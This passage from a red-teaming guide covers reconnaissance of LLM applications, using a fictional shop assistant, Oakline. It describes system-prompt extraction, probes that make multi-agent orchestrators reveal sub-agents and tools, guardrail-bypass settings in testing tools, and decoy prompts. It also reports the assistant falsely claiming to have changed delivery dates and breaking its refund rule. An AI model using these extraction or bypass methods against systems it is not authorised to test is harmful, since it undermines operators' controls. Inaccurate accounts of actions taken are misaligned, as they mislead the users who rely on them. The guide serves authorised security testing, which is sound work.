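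- Work in a test tenant, a separate copy of the application with made-up customers. Unit 42 attacked only agents in its own accounts, and Wang and colleagues ran their own copies of the public CrewAI applications to avoid harming anyone.
- Begin with calls that only read data, and only on the tester's own test records. A read can still do harm if it brings up a real customer's address.
- Set a limit on each payment and on the total, and have someone other than the model enforce it.
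- Agree on a stop rule. The tester should stop and call the client if anything changes outside the test accounts, if a real person's data appears, or if the target turns out to have a tool that nobody mentioned.

The tester should also record every change so that the client can reverse it. The tester should get the client's approval before each action that can't be reversed, such as sending an email.

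A test tenant may differ from the live product. If Oakline's test tenant uses a dummy refund service that accepts every refund, the tester will never find the $100 ceiling. The client should confirm that the test tenant has the same limits, or at least the same settings, as the live product.

### Three limits on one refund

A model's description of what it may do can differ from what its tool accepts, and both can differ from what the system behind the tool permits. Unit 42's Bedrock application had a solar panel agent that was supposed to create support tickets only for panel problems it couldn't resolve. The researchers got it to create a ticket asking for a refund and free credits, and the log showed that the tool accepted their text unchanged. The experiment didn't test whether the company's back end, or a person reading the ticket, would have approved the request.

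On Oakline, the tester can tell the limits apart by requesting refunds on test orders. The shop creates 40 orders in the test tenant, ten at each of four prices. For each order, the tester opens a fresh session, reports that the item arrived damaged, and asks for a refund, with no attempt at persuasion. If Oakline paid every request, the refunds would total $3,000, so the tester and the shop agree to stop at $1,000.

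| Order value | Oakline's replies | Paid to the test card |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | Ten refunds | $40, ten times |
| $60 | Nine referrals to staff, one refund | $60, once |
| $90 | Nine referrals to staff, one refund | $90, once |
| $110 | Nine referrals to staff, one report that the payment system declined the refund | Nothing |

The $40 payments show that the refund tool exists and works. The model followed its $50 rule in most cases above that amount, but the $60 and $90 payments show that nothing behind the model enforces the rule.

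The $110 reply is weaker evidence because the model could have invented the payment problem. The tester therefore asks the shop to check the refund service's log, which contains a rejected request for $110. So the tool passed on the full amount, and the service's limit is between $90 and $110.

Finding the exact refund limit through the chat would be slow, because if the model breaks its rule only once in ten tries, each new amount takes about ten orders. With the shop's permission, the tester can send a few requests straight to the test refund service, which accepts $100 and rejects $101. This step needs more than black-box access, so the profile should say how the tester found the limit.

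| Layer | Limit | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the model says it may do | $50 | Its own statement, and the referrals to staff |
| What the tool accepts | None found | The $110 request that reached the service |
| What the back end permits | $100 | The direct requests |

Promptfoo advises developers to enforce permissions in ordinary software and to treat every tool an LLM can call as if it were public. By that standard, Oakline's real refund limit is $100.

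### Applications made of several agents

Some applications divide work among several agents. One agent, often called the orchestrator or supervisor, talks to the user and passes jobs to the others, which may have tools it lacks. A tester who mistakes the group for a single agent could easily miss those tools.

Ordinary use can hint that an application delegates work to other agents. A request that covers two subjects may take much longer than a request about either one alone, or the two halves of the answer may differ in tone and layout. A single model with several tools could produce the same signs, so the tester should ask more questions before concluding that other agents are involved.

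The orchestrator is the best place to start, because it needs information about the other agents to assign them work. In a 2025 study, Unit 42 built the same investment assistant in two frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. The assistant had an orchestrator that handled the conversation, a news agent that could search the web and read pages, and a stock agent that could use a database, fetch share prices and run code. The researchers asked the orchestrator to list the agents and told it not to pass the question on. To learn about one agent's instructions and tools, they named that agent in the request, which the orchestrator typically forwarded. The approach worked in both frameworks, but Unit 42 gives no success rates.

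Some applications put a router in front of the supervisor. In Amazon Bedrock, the router sends simple requests straight to one specialist, and the supervisor receives only complicated ones. Unit 42 checked for a router with a message that asked for different replies depending on which parts of Amazon's default instructions the model had been given. This would probably fail if the developer had rewritten those instructions. To reach the supervisor with or without a router, the researchers asked about something too broad for any one specialist. The demonstration application managed energy use, and the researchers inferred from the supervisor's answer that its specialists covered forecasting, solar panels and peak demand. Amazon's protections were off during these tests, and its guardrail against prompt attacks blocked the same messages when the researchers turned it on.

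Users often can't address the inner agents directly. Wang and colleagues sent a message with a form, and asked each agent to add its name, instructions and tools to the form, then copy the form and the message into its output for the next agent. They took the number of distinct names as the number of agents. On the artificial applications, their F1 scores for finding agents were between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means finding every real agent and adding no false ones. Agents were much easier to find than tools. Because agents copy the message into their output, it could also end up in a support ticket or an email, so testers should only use this method in a test tenant.

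In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a similar form and averaged 0.944 for agents and 0.939 for the links between them, across three frameworks and five arrangements. Chains of agents were the easiest to map. Branched arrangements were harder, probably because several agents could have sent the same information. An LLM settled conflicting replies by taking the majority answer and filled obvious gaps in the map with plausible agents or links. A tester who copies this method should mark those additions as guesses.

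Filters can easily block questions about agents' identities. *WebWeaver* (2026) avoids these questions and uses the content of the agents' conversations to infer which agents are connected. But its attacker first takes over one agent and reads the messages it receives, which a black-box tester can't do.

Developers can also plant false links between agents. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that runs the real arrangement in private while showing outsiders text that suggests a different one. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds fake messages between agents that don't normally communicate, choosing messages that barely affect the final answer. This reduced the best attack's F1 score for identifying links from over 0.87 to 0.62, even though the attacker had the agents' messages.

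Neither defence changes which agents exist, so a tester's list of agent roles is more reliable than a map of which agents communicate with each other. The inventory should keep the two separate and mark each link as provisional until the tester can confirm it in the client's logs.

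## How testing tools automate the discovery step

The tester has so far questioned Oakline by hand, and the paired probes and refund orders alone took at least 140 messages. Several testing tools include a discovery agent that does the questioning and writes the target profile. This saves work, but the agent mostly records the target's own description of itself.

### The discovery loop

HouYi, the framework from 2023, prepared its questions in advance and interpreted all the answers together at the end. A discovery agent chooses each question after reading the earlier replies:

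```
profile = purpose, limits, tools, users (all "unknown")
log = empty

repeat until the message budget runs out:
    question = most useful next question, given profile and log
    reply = send question to target
    add question and reply to log
    update profile from log
    if enough is known: stop

write a summary of profile for the attack generator
```

An LLM can handle the steps that need judgement, while ordinary code sends the messages and counts them.

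In *Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents*, Klein, an engineer at Promptfoo, gives a sample conversation in which the company's agent asks an assistant what services it provides. The assistant mentions account management. The agent asks how that works and learns that the assistant can create support tickets. Two more questions reveal the ticket tool's name and that it takes a customer number, a description and a severity. A tester who didn't already know about the tool could not have prepared these follow-up questions in advance.

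The sample ends with the agent requesting a critical support ticket for a broken router. On a live product, this could send an engineer to investigate a fault that doesn't exist, so a discovery agent needs the same test accounts, limits and stop rules as a human tester.

Klein also explains why Promptfoo added reconnaissance. In his example, an older attack tries to get a shop's assistant to reveal another customer's orders, using a fictional scenario, an emergency and a claim to be a lawyer. None of these can work, because the shop's code takes the customer's identity from the website login, not from the model. Given this information, an attack generator could try something else.

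Klein's system uses its findings to rank possible attacks. On a deliberately vulnerable practice agent, it gave a priority score of 0.98 to a database tool that let any user run commands. It also saves details for later attacks, such as a patient number that one tool reveals and another accepts. The resulting profile can contain personal data, so the tester should store it as carefully as the client stores its customer records. Klein doesn't report how often the reconnaissance was right or how much it improved the attacks.

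### Deciding when enough is known

The stopping decision is the weakest part of the loop, because the agent can't see what it has missed. Suppose an agent stops as soon as all four parts of the profile have an entry. On Oakline, it might finish after three questions:

| Question | Oakline's reply | What the agent adds to the profile |
|---|---|---|
| What do you help with? | Deliveries, orders and returns for the shop's customers | Purpose and users |
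| What can't you help with? | Other customers' orders | Limits: one privacy rule |
| What can you look up? | Orders and help articles | Tools: two searches |

The profile now looks complete, but it lacks the refund tool, the $50 rule, the competitor rule and the card filter. An attack generator using this profile would probably produce privacy attacks and no refund requests.

A better rule is to keep asking about each part until several questions in a row reveal nothing new, with a cap on the total number of questions. ExtraHerO's stopping rule for prompt extraction works roughly like this. If the agent reaches the cap early, it should leave the unfinished parts as "unknown". The agent will still miss a tool that never appears in the model's answers, so a long run without new information doesn't prove the profile is complete.

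### Conversation state and cost

Follow-up questions make sense only if the target has access to the earlier messages. Some applications store the history and use a session ID to find it. Others require the caller to resend the whole history with every message. Palo Alto Networks' *REST API or Streaming or WebSocket Connection Method* describes settings for both kinds.

A wrong setting can make a profile inaccurate without causing an error. For example, if every message opens a new session and the agent asks what "this tool" needs, the model has no earlier messages to identify the tool and may guess.

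A target's memory of the conversation can also mislead the agent. If Oakline wrongly claims that it can change a delivery date, it may well keep describing that ability for the rest of the conversation. The agent should therefore follow up a lead within one session, then repeat the important questions in new sessions.

Long conversations cost more, because the model processes the history again for each reply. Suppose each question and its answer add 200 tokens. Leaving aside the system prompt, 20 questions in separate sessions use about 20 × 200 = 4,000 tokens. In a single conversation, the model processes 200 tokens in the first round, 400 in the second, and 4,000 in the twentieth:

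200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 200 × 210 = 42,000 tokens

With 100 questions, the total is about a million. The agent's own LLM also has to read the log, which adds to the bill.

Trying to get past refusals can take many more messages. Mindgard's command for discovering tools has an optional setting that tries to get around guardrails. The company warns that this setting sends about 100 to 150 additional requests. A target that allows 50 requests a minute could accept these in two or three minutes, but that many related messages could trigger a defence that monitors whole conversations, such as AdvGuard.

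Mindgard's results page lists the tools that the target mentioned most often, along with their parameters. The tester should open the exchanges behind each entry, since a model can repeat the same wrong guess many times.

### Promptfoo's Target Discovery Agent

Promptfoo's *Target Discovery* describes an agent that the tester starts with `promptfoo redteam discover`. The agent questions the target until it decides it has enough information, but the documentation doesn't define "enough" or give a typical number of questions. The agent then reports on the target's purpose, limitations, tools and users, the same four parts as the target profile.

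The agent reports what the target "believes" its purpose, limitations and users to be, and which tools it "divulged". These labels are careful to present the answers as the target's claims. "Divulged" is slightly misleading, though, because it suggests that the target revealed a real, secret tool, when the model may have invented it.

The tester then moves the answers into the "purpose" field of Promptfoo's main configuration. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, this description of the application guides attack generation. If the tester leaves the field empty, Promptfoo infers a purpose from the prompts in the configuration. That works for a developer whose configuration includes the system prompt, but a black-box tester's configuration may contain little more than a placeholder for the user's message.

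The careful labels are easy to lose during this step. "The target believes it can refund up to $50" may become "The application refunds up to $50", and the attack generator and grader will then treat a claim as a fact. A better entry for Oakline would be "Oakline told us once that it refunds up to $50; not yet tested".

Promptfoo also lets the tester define several contexts, each with its own purpose and grading. For Oakline, one context could describe a customer and another a staff member, so the grader doesn't apply the customer's limits to both.

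Some of Promptfoo's tests repeat questions from the discovery step, but an answer counts as a failure. These tests check whether an application reveals its tools, system prompt or underlying model. The discovery agent's exchanges with the application may therefore already contain such failures.

The discovery command relies on a remote service, so a tester on a network without internet access probably can't use it. According to Promptfoo's troubleshooting advice, users should log in if the service refuses access, wait if they have sent too many requests, and try again later if the service is down. An outdated copy of the program can also fail because it requests a task that the server doesn't recognise.

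Discovery also seems to send the target's replies off the tester's computer. Promptfoo doesn't store them except after errors, when they may appear in its cloud error logs. Its project page has a promise that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine, but a tester shouldn't assume that this covers discovery. If Oakline might reveal a real customer's address, the shop should approve the remote service first.

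### A mistake in the field-mapping table

Promptfoo's documentation includes a table that tells users where to put the four answers. One column is for the version that companies host themselves, and the other is for Promptfoo Cloud. This version shortens the field names:

| Discovery answer | Self-hosted field | Cloud field |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Main purpose | Main purpose |
| Limitations | Limitations, or rules the attacker should know | What the application can access |
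| Tools | What the application can access | What the application should *not* be able to access |
| User | Who the red-team user is | What types of users the application has |

The self-hosted column makes sense, but the Cloud column lists the application's limitations under things it can access and its tools under things it must not access. This is almost certainly a documentation error, since an application should normally use the tools its developer has connected.

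A tester who followed the Cloud column would record Oakline's refund tool and order lookup as forbidden. The attack generator might then write attacks to make Oakline look up an order, which is part of its normal job, and the grader might report an ordinary $38 refund as a breach. The $50 limit would be in the field for things Oakline can access, so the grader might also fail to recognise an $80 refund as a violation. An LLM could still work out that "no refunds above $50" is a rule, whatever field it is in, but it would have more trouble noticing the misplaced tools, because a list of forbidden systems looks plausible.

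The tester should list tools under what the application can access, and limits on access under what it should not access. The $50 rule restricts how Oakline uses a tool it is allowed to have, so the tester could add it to the description of the main purpose instead.

### Promptfoo's place at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform where companies develop and run AI agents. The deal had not closed at the time, but Promptfoo's project page now describes it as part of OpenAI. The software remains open source under the MIT licence, which lets others use and modify it. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the company's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep serving existing customers.

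OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide presents Promptfoo as the open-source option and OpenAI Red Teaming as a managed service for enterprise customers. The guide doesn't mention a discovery agent in the managed service, so customers may want to ask whether it has one before assuming it works like Promptfoo. OpenAI limits the service to code and other assets that the customer owns or has express permission to test.

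### Palo Alto Networks' Target Profiling

Palo Alto Networks (2026) added target profiling to its commercial testing product, Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming, in February. It combines supplied context from the tester with inferred context from an agent. Palo Alto Networks' *Open AI and Hugging Face Connection Method* gives the steps for one type of connection:

1. The tester connects the target and can enter its rate limit and the error code that it returns when a guardrail blocks something.
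2. The tester must enter the industry and the application's use case, such as customer service. A list of competitors is optional.
3. The tester can upload documents that describe the target's purpose and normal replies. The grader, which the company calls a judge, reads them to avoid reporting normal behaviour as a failure.
4. The tester enables Agentic Profiling, and an agent questions the target.
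5. The product adds the agent's findings to the profile for use in later scans.

If Oakline's card filter returned its own error code, the tool could distinguish the filter's blocks from the model's refusals without paired probes, which could save the tester a lot of work. But many chat products probably return a guardrail's message as an ordinary reply, and this setting would not help with those.

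The profile has fields for the underlying model, general design, system prompt, tools, supported languages and banned keywords. It highlights the entries that AI filled in, so the tester can see which ones are guesses without keeping a separate record. The tester can also correct them.

Only some scans use the profile. Palo Alto Networks' *Get Started with Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming* describes three kinds: one sends attacks from a library, one sends the customer's own prompts, and one has an LLM write attacks during the scan. The company documents the profile's use in the third kind.

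The product also shows whether profiling is in progress, complete, partial or failed. According to Palo Alto Networks' *View Target*, testers can start any kind of scan while profiling is still running, or skip profiling. But according to another documentation page, users should wait or fill in the required fields by hand. Testers comparing two scans should therefore check that both used the same profile, because otherwise a better result may only mean that the second scan started later.

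Since April, every request from the product, including profiling requests, has carried an identifier in its header. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) recommends using the identifier to find test traffic in the logs and reduce false alarms for the security team. But if the client's monitoring ignores traffic with this identifier, the test won't show whether the monitoring would have caught a real attacker.

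Palo Alto Networks' claims about benefits have less support. *Advanced Target Profiling for Context-Aware AI Red Teaming* promises more accurate assessments and an agent that discovers rate limits, guardrails and system prompts without manual input, but it gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. The company's marketing page, *AI Red Teaming*, promises that the agent gathers "all details" about the target. That is hard to believe, given how many tools Wang and colleagues missed when they questioned applications from outside.

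A sample profile in cdot65's *redteam targets*, the manual for an unofficial command-line program, has the status "completed", but its system prompt is empty. Its underlying model is listed only as "transformer", the general design behind most LLMs. A tester should therefore read the fields rather than trust the status, though one shortened example is too little to tell how often this happens.

The sample's list of competitors also came from AI. It names makers of chatbot software, such as Rasa, which is a fair guess for a target whose stated use is just "Chatbot". But if Oakline's tester gave an equally vague description, the list might contain chatbot companies instead of furniture shops, and the grader could miss breaches of the competitor rule.

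### How current tools get their context

Not all testing tools have a discovery step. The setup in Promptfoo's *Getting started* guide doesn't depend on one, but the user must at least describe the application. The red-team command from the security company Snyk reads a file that describes how to reach the target, then sends attacks for the goals the tester has chosen.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework, can also attack without a profile. Microsoft describes RedTeamingAttack as its simplest multi-turn attack. It runs the usual loop of attack generator, target and grader, starting from an objective set by the tester. Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack* page gives a default limit of ten turns and lists no setting for a target profile. The attacking model can adapt to the responses it receives, but it has to use the same ten messages to learn about Oakline and to attack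 it.

| Tool | Questions the live target before attacking | Reads code or configuration for context | Description the tester must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo's discovery command | Yes, about purpose, limits, tools and users | No | None |
| Promptfoo's ordinary setup | No | Can infer the purpose from configured prompts | The application's purpose |
| Palo Alto Networks | Yes, if the tester enables profiling | No, but the grader reads uploaded documents | Industry and use case |
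| Mindgard's tool discovery | Yes, about tools and their parameters | No | None |
| Snyk's red-team command | No such step listed | Reads a file about the connection | None beyond the connection and goals |
| PyRIT's simplest multi-turn attack | No | No | An objective for the attack |

Some tools can also use source code. SkillsMP, a directory of instructions for AI coding assistants, lists instructions for Promptfoo that help an assistant identify the target and its likely threats from the code. A tester with only a chat window can't do this unless the client shares some code.

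For Oakline, the refund service's code would be especially useful. The model has no information about the $100 ceiling, so no discovery agent could learn it by asking, but a program that reads the code could find it without requesting a refund.

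## Checking whether the inferred profile is true

Oakline's profile now mixes behavior the tester has observed with Oakline's descriptions of itself. The tester can check each entry by turning it into a prediction about what the target will do, then testing that prediction. Asking Oakline again is a weaker check, because a target can give the same wrong answer every time.

### How a profile goes wrong

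Some errors come from confabulation. A model can copy out its system prompt because the text is part of its input, but it has no similar text to copy when asked how it behaves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had nine models predict their own behaviour in nine tests. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this, but it did on some subjects.

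Across all the models and tests, the correlation between the models' predictions of their own behaviour and their actual behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their answers about AI assistants in general predicted their own behaviour a little better, with a correlation of 0.16. The models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of a generic assistant.

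These tests covered behaviour, not the contents of system prompts, so they don't show that Oakline would misquote its refund rule. But they suggest that even an exact quotation of the rule is weak evidence of how often the model obeys it.

A model can also be wrong about how it will answer a single prompt in front of it. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the researchers added a short misleading statement to a question and asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the change would affect their answers. Both models predicted that it wouldn't, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

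Other errors come from decoy prompts, which are false instructions that a developer plants for attackers to find. In an example from *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024), the real prompt tells the model to classify text as positive or negative, but the attacker recovers a decoy about a superhero who wants to save the world. However, in *PSM*'s experiments, leakage with a decoy was often about the same as with no defence. It fell from 78% to 62% in one test and rose from 32% to 40% in another.

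A disclosure can also be true but incomplete. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to see how chatbots' system prompts begin. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for its prompt, it repeated their question. They then asked for the first line, and repeatedly for the next, until they had what they call an approximation of the whole prompt. With this method, a tester who stops early will miss rules, and continuing too long may produce invented lines, because asking for the next line implies that there is one.

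Two true disclosures of a prompt can also differ. Oakline may use one prompt for staff and another for customers, and some companies test two versions of a prompt on different users. A prompt may even change daily. The copy of Claude 3's prompt in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* included that day's date, so a perfect copy made the next day would not have matched it.

Developers also revise their prompts during a test. Zheng and colleagues describe their JustAsk results as a snapshot from January 2026 and note that the providers could change the prompts at any time. If Oakline's developer raised the refund limit to $75 on a Wednesday, the tester's notes from Tuesday and Thursday would conflict even though both were correct.

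### When agreement is evidence

Many extraction studies have no real prompt to compare with, so they check whether different attempts agree. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* argues that if different requests recover the same text, the model is less likely to have made it up.

The researchers tested this on prompts they already knew. They sent up to 105 requests per prompt and trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained, given the other extractions of the same prompt. When this model was at least 90% confident in an extraction, it was right more than 90% of the time for most of the LLMs tested.

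The confidence check helped less with GPT-4 than with an older model, Alpaca-7B, because most of the GPT-4 extractions were right anyway. A tester who believed every best guess from GPT-4 would have been right 86% of the time, counting a guess as right if it contained at least nine-tenths of the real prompt. With Alpaca-7B, the check raised the share of correct guesses from 68% to about 80%. Every target in these experiments had a real prompt to find.

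Agreement is useful only if false answers would have disagreed. Suppose the tester thinks a claim about Oakline's prompt is as likely to be true as false, and expects a true claim to come up consistently 90% of the time. The effect of finding agreement depends on how often a false claim would also come up consistently:

| Claim | Chance of agreement if false | Chance that it is true, after agreement |
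|---|---|---|
| The prompt tells Oakline to decline harmful requests | 80%, because most models describe themselves this way | 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53% |
| The refund tool needs a particular four-letter reason code | 1%, because a guess would vary | 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01) = 99% |

The percentages in the middle column are guesses, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values. The exception is a decoy, which can contain odd details and still come back identical every time.

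In their survey of leaked prompts, Yang and colleagues relied on matching replies when they couldn't reach the developer. A successful decoy could have passed that check, so their confirmations from developers are much stronger evidence.

### JustAsk's evidence for its consistency score

JustAsk uses a consistency score to measure how well the extracted texts agree. It converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculates how similar the lists are. The final score is the average of the similarity between two attempts with the same strategy and the similarity between attempts with different strategies. A score of 0.7 or more counts as success.

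An example in the paper's appendix shows the weakness of this check. Two strategies recover text from an unnamed model, and both texts describe a helpful, harmless and honest assistant that declines illegal requests. Zheng and colleagues count the texts' similarity of 0.891 as a successful extraction "with high confidence", but a model could have written either text without a system prompt.

JustAsk's best supporting evidence comes from Claude Code, whose system prompts other people had already recovered by decompiling the software. JustAsk's version of the prompt for the code-exploring subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled one, and both contained the same ban on changing files. The planning subagent's prompt also matched, including a four-step planning process.

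The paper shows this comparison for only two of Claude Code's five agents. It also leaves unclear how complete the main agent's text was. The introduction gives the length of that text as 6,973 tokens, but the detailed results give 1,707, and 6,973 is the total for all five agents.

The second check used Grok 4.1 Fast, whose prompt xAI had published. JustAsk's version had a similarity of 0.89 to the official text and included unusual details, such as the tags around the policy section and the name of a subscription. This is convincing evidence that JustAsk can recover a real prompt, although Grok may have learned some of the published text in training. Grok was the only one of the 41 models to give its prompt word for word, so its result may not apply to the other 40.

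Zheng and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to known prompts. (This is unrelated to the 0.94 for Claude Code.) They conclude that high consistency "reliably" indicates an accurate extraction. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- The paper doesn't give the number of measurements or models behind the figure.
- The measurements seem to come from successive turns of the same conversations. Both numbers would normally rise as a conversation reveals more, so they could be strongly correlated even if consistency were no help in telling a true extraction from a false one.
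- The researchers built the known prompts for their defence tests from earlier JustAsk extractions. A typical one names the model and its developer, asks for helpful, safe and honest answers, and lists harmful topics to refuse. If the correlation comes from these prompts, a model could have scored well on both measures by describing itself in the usual way.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make the two numbers equal. Three models appear both in the main experiment, which measured agreement, and in the defence tests, which compared undefended prompts with the real text:

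| Model | Agreement between attempts | Similarity to a known prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.874 | 0.600 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.909 | 0.790 |

The columns come from different prompts, so this isn't a direct test. Still, reading a consistency of 0.87 as "87% accurate" is probably too optimistic.

The paper's remaining argument is that the recovered prompts have the structure that earlier research describes. It reports that 91% explicitly state priorities, such as putting the developer's instructions above the user's. But the full results mark a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41 models. A model that had learned how system prompts usually look could also produce the expected structure without having a system prompt.

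### What JustAsk's results leave unproven

Zheng and colleagues concede in their limitations that, without a public prompt to compare, the score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". Their results include clear cases where the attempts agreed on something false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never gave the right name under any JustAsk strategy. All 11 passed the 0.7 threshold. Baidu's ERNIE, for example, named "OpenCore AI" as its developer and scored 0.746.

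The score can also stay high when extractions contradict each other. Extractions from StepFun's Step3 identified it as a DeepSeek model under three strategies, an OpenAI model under a fourth, and a StepFun model, which is correct, under a fifth. Step3 still scored 0.770, because the score compares whole texts and a conflict over one fact barely changes it. A $50 limit in one extraction and a $500 limit in another would probably make little difference either. The tester should therefore compare extractions claim by claim.

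Averaging the two parts of the score causes a similar problem. GLM-4.7 scored 0.931 when JustAsk repeated a strategy and 0.650 when it changed strategy, but its average of 0.791 counts as a success. Four other models also passed despite scoring below 0.7 when the strategy changed. Agreement between differently worded questions is better evidence, because repeating one question may only repeat any assumption it contains.

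The paper doesn't show that every model had a system prompt. JustAsk reached the models through an API, where the caller normally supplies the system prompt, and the researchers give no evidence that each provider had added a hidden one. They also don't report running JustAsk on a model with an empty system prompt, which would have shown how high the consistency score goes when there is no prompt to extract. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document that it could quote, and that denial may have been true.

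It is also unclear how many models have both parts of the score. The full results list both parts for all 41 models, but according to the caption above them, only 2 models have a same-strategy score and only 32 have a between-strategy score.

The published logs don't resolve this. They record a single attempt on MiniMax M2.1, with a note that no further validation was needed, but MiniMax has both parts of the score, and each part requires at least two attempts. The logs for Grok show two attempts with different strategies, which could produce its between-strategy score but not the other part. The researchers may have filled the gaps with later runs and not updated the caption. Until they explain the discrepancy, the number of repeated measurements behind the result on all 41 models is best treated as uncertain.

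### Measuring how faithful a recovered prompt is

Researchers who know the real prompt can score the recovered one against it. A tester of Oakline can't, but needs to understand these scores to judge an extraction tool's advertised accuracy.

ROUGE-L measures how many tokens two texts share in the same order, even if other tokens come between them. The longest such shared sequence is called the longest common subsequence (LCS), and the score combines two fractions:

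Recall = LCS ÷ tokens in the real prompt

Precision = LCS ÷ tokens in the recovered prompt

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues, who built ExtraHerO, show that a false version of an instruction can score high on ROUGE-L. In their example, the real instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and write a summary. The false version keeps nearly all the wording but tells the agent to refuse each of these actions. The real instruction has 22 tokens, the false one has 28, and they share 21 in the same order. Recall is therefore 21 ÷ 22 = 95%, precision is 21 ÷ 28 = 75%, and ROUGE-L, which combines the two, is 84%.

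A second version correctly tells the agent to retrieve future appointments and give a short overview, but in different words and a different layout. It shares only six tokens in order with the original, so its ROUGE-L score is 27%. A tester using ROUGE-L to choose between the two would pick the other version, which turns a permission into a ban.

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* counts a prompt as leaked if ROUGE-L recall is at least 90%, so the false version would pass. Neither version would pass the paper's stricter measure, which requires every sentence to match exactly. Measures based on meaning can also favor the false version. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, is 96.72 for the false version and 86.53 for the faithful one. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the meaning of the text as a whole instead, but they don't report that score for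 this example.

They also propose structural keyword matching, their name for ExtraHerO's key-term score. It measures the share of the real prompt's key terms that also appear in the recovered prompt. Because it ignores filler words and layout, it scores paraphrases more fairly than ROUGE-L.

But the method doesn't penalize additions, so the stock-control bot's prompt got full marks despite its invented duties. It can also miss a reversed rule, because the LLM that lists the key terms is told to leave out generic verbs, and "access" and "refuse to access" may differ only in such a verb. On Oakline, the false claim "refunds above $50 need no staff approval" would probably match every key term in the real rule.

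Another measure compares behaviour. Li and colleagues ran one model with the real prompt and another with the recovered prompt, then compared their replies to ten ordinary questions. The questions are general, such as what the assistant's role is, and none would reveal a wrong refund limit. The comparison worked better on agents, where the researchers also compared actions. Prompts recovered by older extraction methods often produced replies with a similar meaning but mostly failed to reproduce the agent's actions.

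A successful attack doesn't prove that the profile is true. Li and colleagues added recovered prompts to a simple injection attack and measured how often it worked. It succeeded 13% of the time without a recovered prompt and 77% of the time with one recovered by ExtraHerO. It succeeded 41% of the time with prompts recovered by output2prompt, even though these contained almost none of the real key terms. The researchers also changed the attack's wording when they added a recovered prompt, which may explain some of the improvement.

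### The prediction test

A tester without the real prompt can still check whether the profile predicts what the target does:

1. Split the profile into separate claims. "Pays refunds up to $50 and passes the rest to staff" is two claims, and one could be true without the other.
2. For each claim, write down what the target should do if it is true and what it should do if it is false. If these are the same, the test can't help.
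3. Write a new probe that doesn't mention the claim. A question about "your refund limit" invites the model to invent one.
4. Decide the number of tries and the passing result in advance. The usual sampling limits apply, so ten successes in a row still leave room for occasional failures.
5. Run each try in a fresh session, and record what happens in preference to what the target says about itself. A payment, a changed record or a blocked message is an effect, while "I have issued your refund" is only testimony.
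6. Repeat a few of the tests on the last day. If the results have changed, the target may have changed too.

The probe should closely resemble the situation the attack will use. Blandfort and Pawar had an LLM write new scenarios from a description of each behaviour test, then tested the models on them. The models' behaviour in these scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with their behaviour in the original tests. So how Oakline handles a damaged lamp may be a poor guide to how it handles a late sofa.

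A correct prediction also needs to be compared with how other assistants behave. In the same study, the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53, far better than any of the model's self-descriptions did. If Oakline declines to write malware, as predicted, that doesn't show that its system prompt contains a rule against it, because nearly any assistant would decline. Sending the same probe to a general assistant shows whether the result is specific to Oakline.

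### Twelve claims about Oakline

Suppose the draft profile contains 12 claims, some from the tester's earlier probes and some from a discovery agent. The tester runs new tests in the test tenant with test orders.

| Claim | New test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It pays refunds itself | Five $30 requests at night, when no staff are working | $30 arrives on the test card each time | Confirmed |
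| 2. It looks up current order data | The shop changes a delivery date during the chat | The next reply gives the new date | Confirmed |
| 3. It reads the help articles | The shop publishes an article about an invented fabric | It repeats the article's washing instructions | Confirmed |
| 4. It usually passes refunds above $50 to staff | Ten $55 requests | Nine referrals with no payment | Confirmed |
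| 5. The refund service rejects anything above $100 | A direct request to the service for $105 | Rejected | Confirmed, with more than black-box access |
| 6. It blocks messages that contain a card number | Ten new questions with a different test card number | The fixed message each time | Confirmed |
| 7. It usually avoids naming competitors | Ten new questions about where else to buy a lamp | No shop named | Confirmed |
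| 8. The competitor rule is in the system prompt | None, because other causes could look the same | Oakline says so | Testimony |
| 9. Staff accounts have the same tools | None without a staff account | Oakline says so | Testimony |
| 10. A person reads every referral | None, because this happens outside the chat | Oakline says so | Testimony |
| 11. It can change delivery dates | Five requests to move a delivery | Five replies report success, but no date changes | Contradicted |
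| 12. It never pays more than $50 | The same ten $55 requests | One payment of $55 | Contradicted |

Repeated questioning would probably have given claim 11 a high consistency score, since Oakline reported success every time. The test account shows that all five replies were false.

The same ten orders confirm claim 4 and contradict claim 12. "Usually" and "never" are easy to confuse in a summary, but only "usually" describes what Oakline does.

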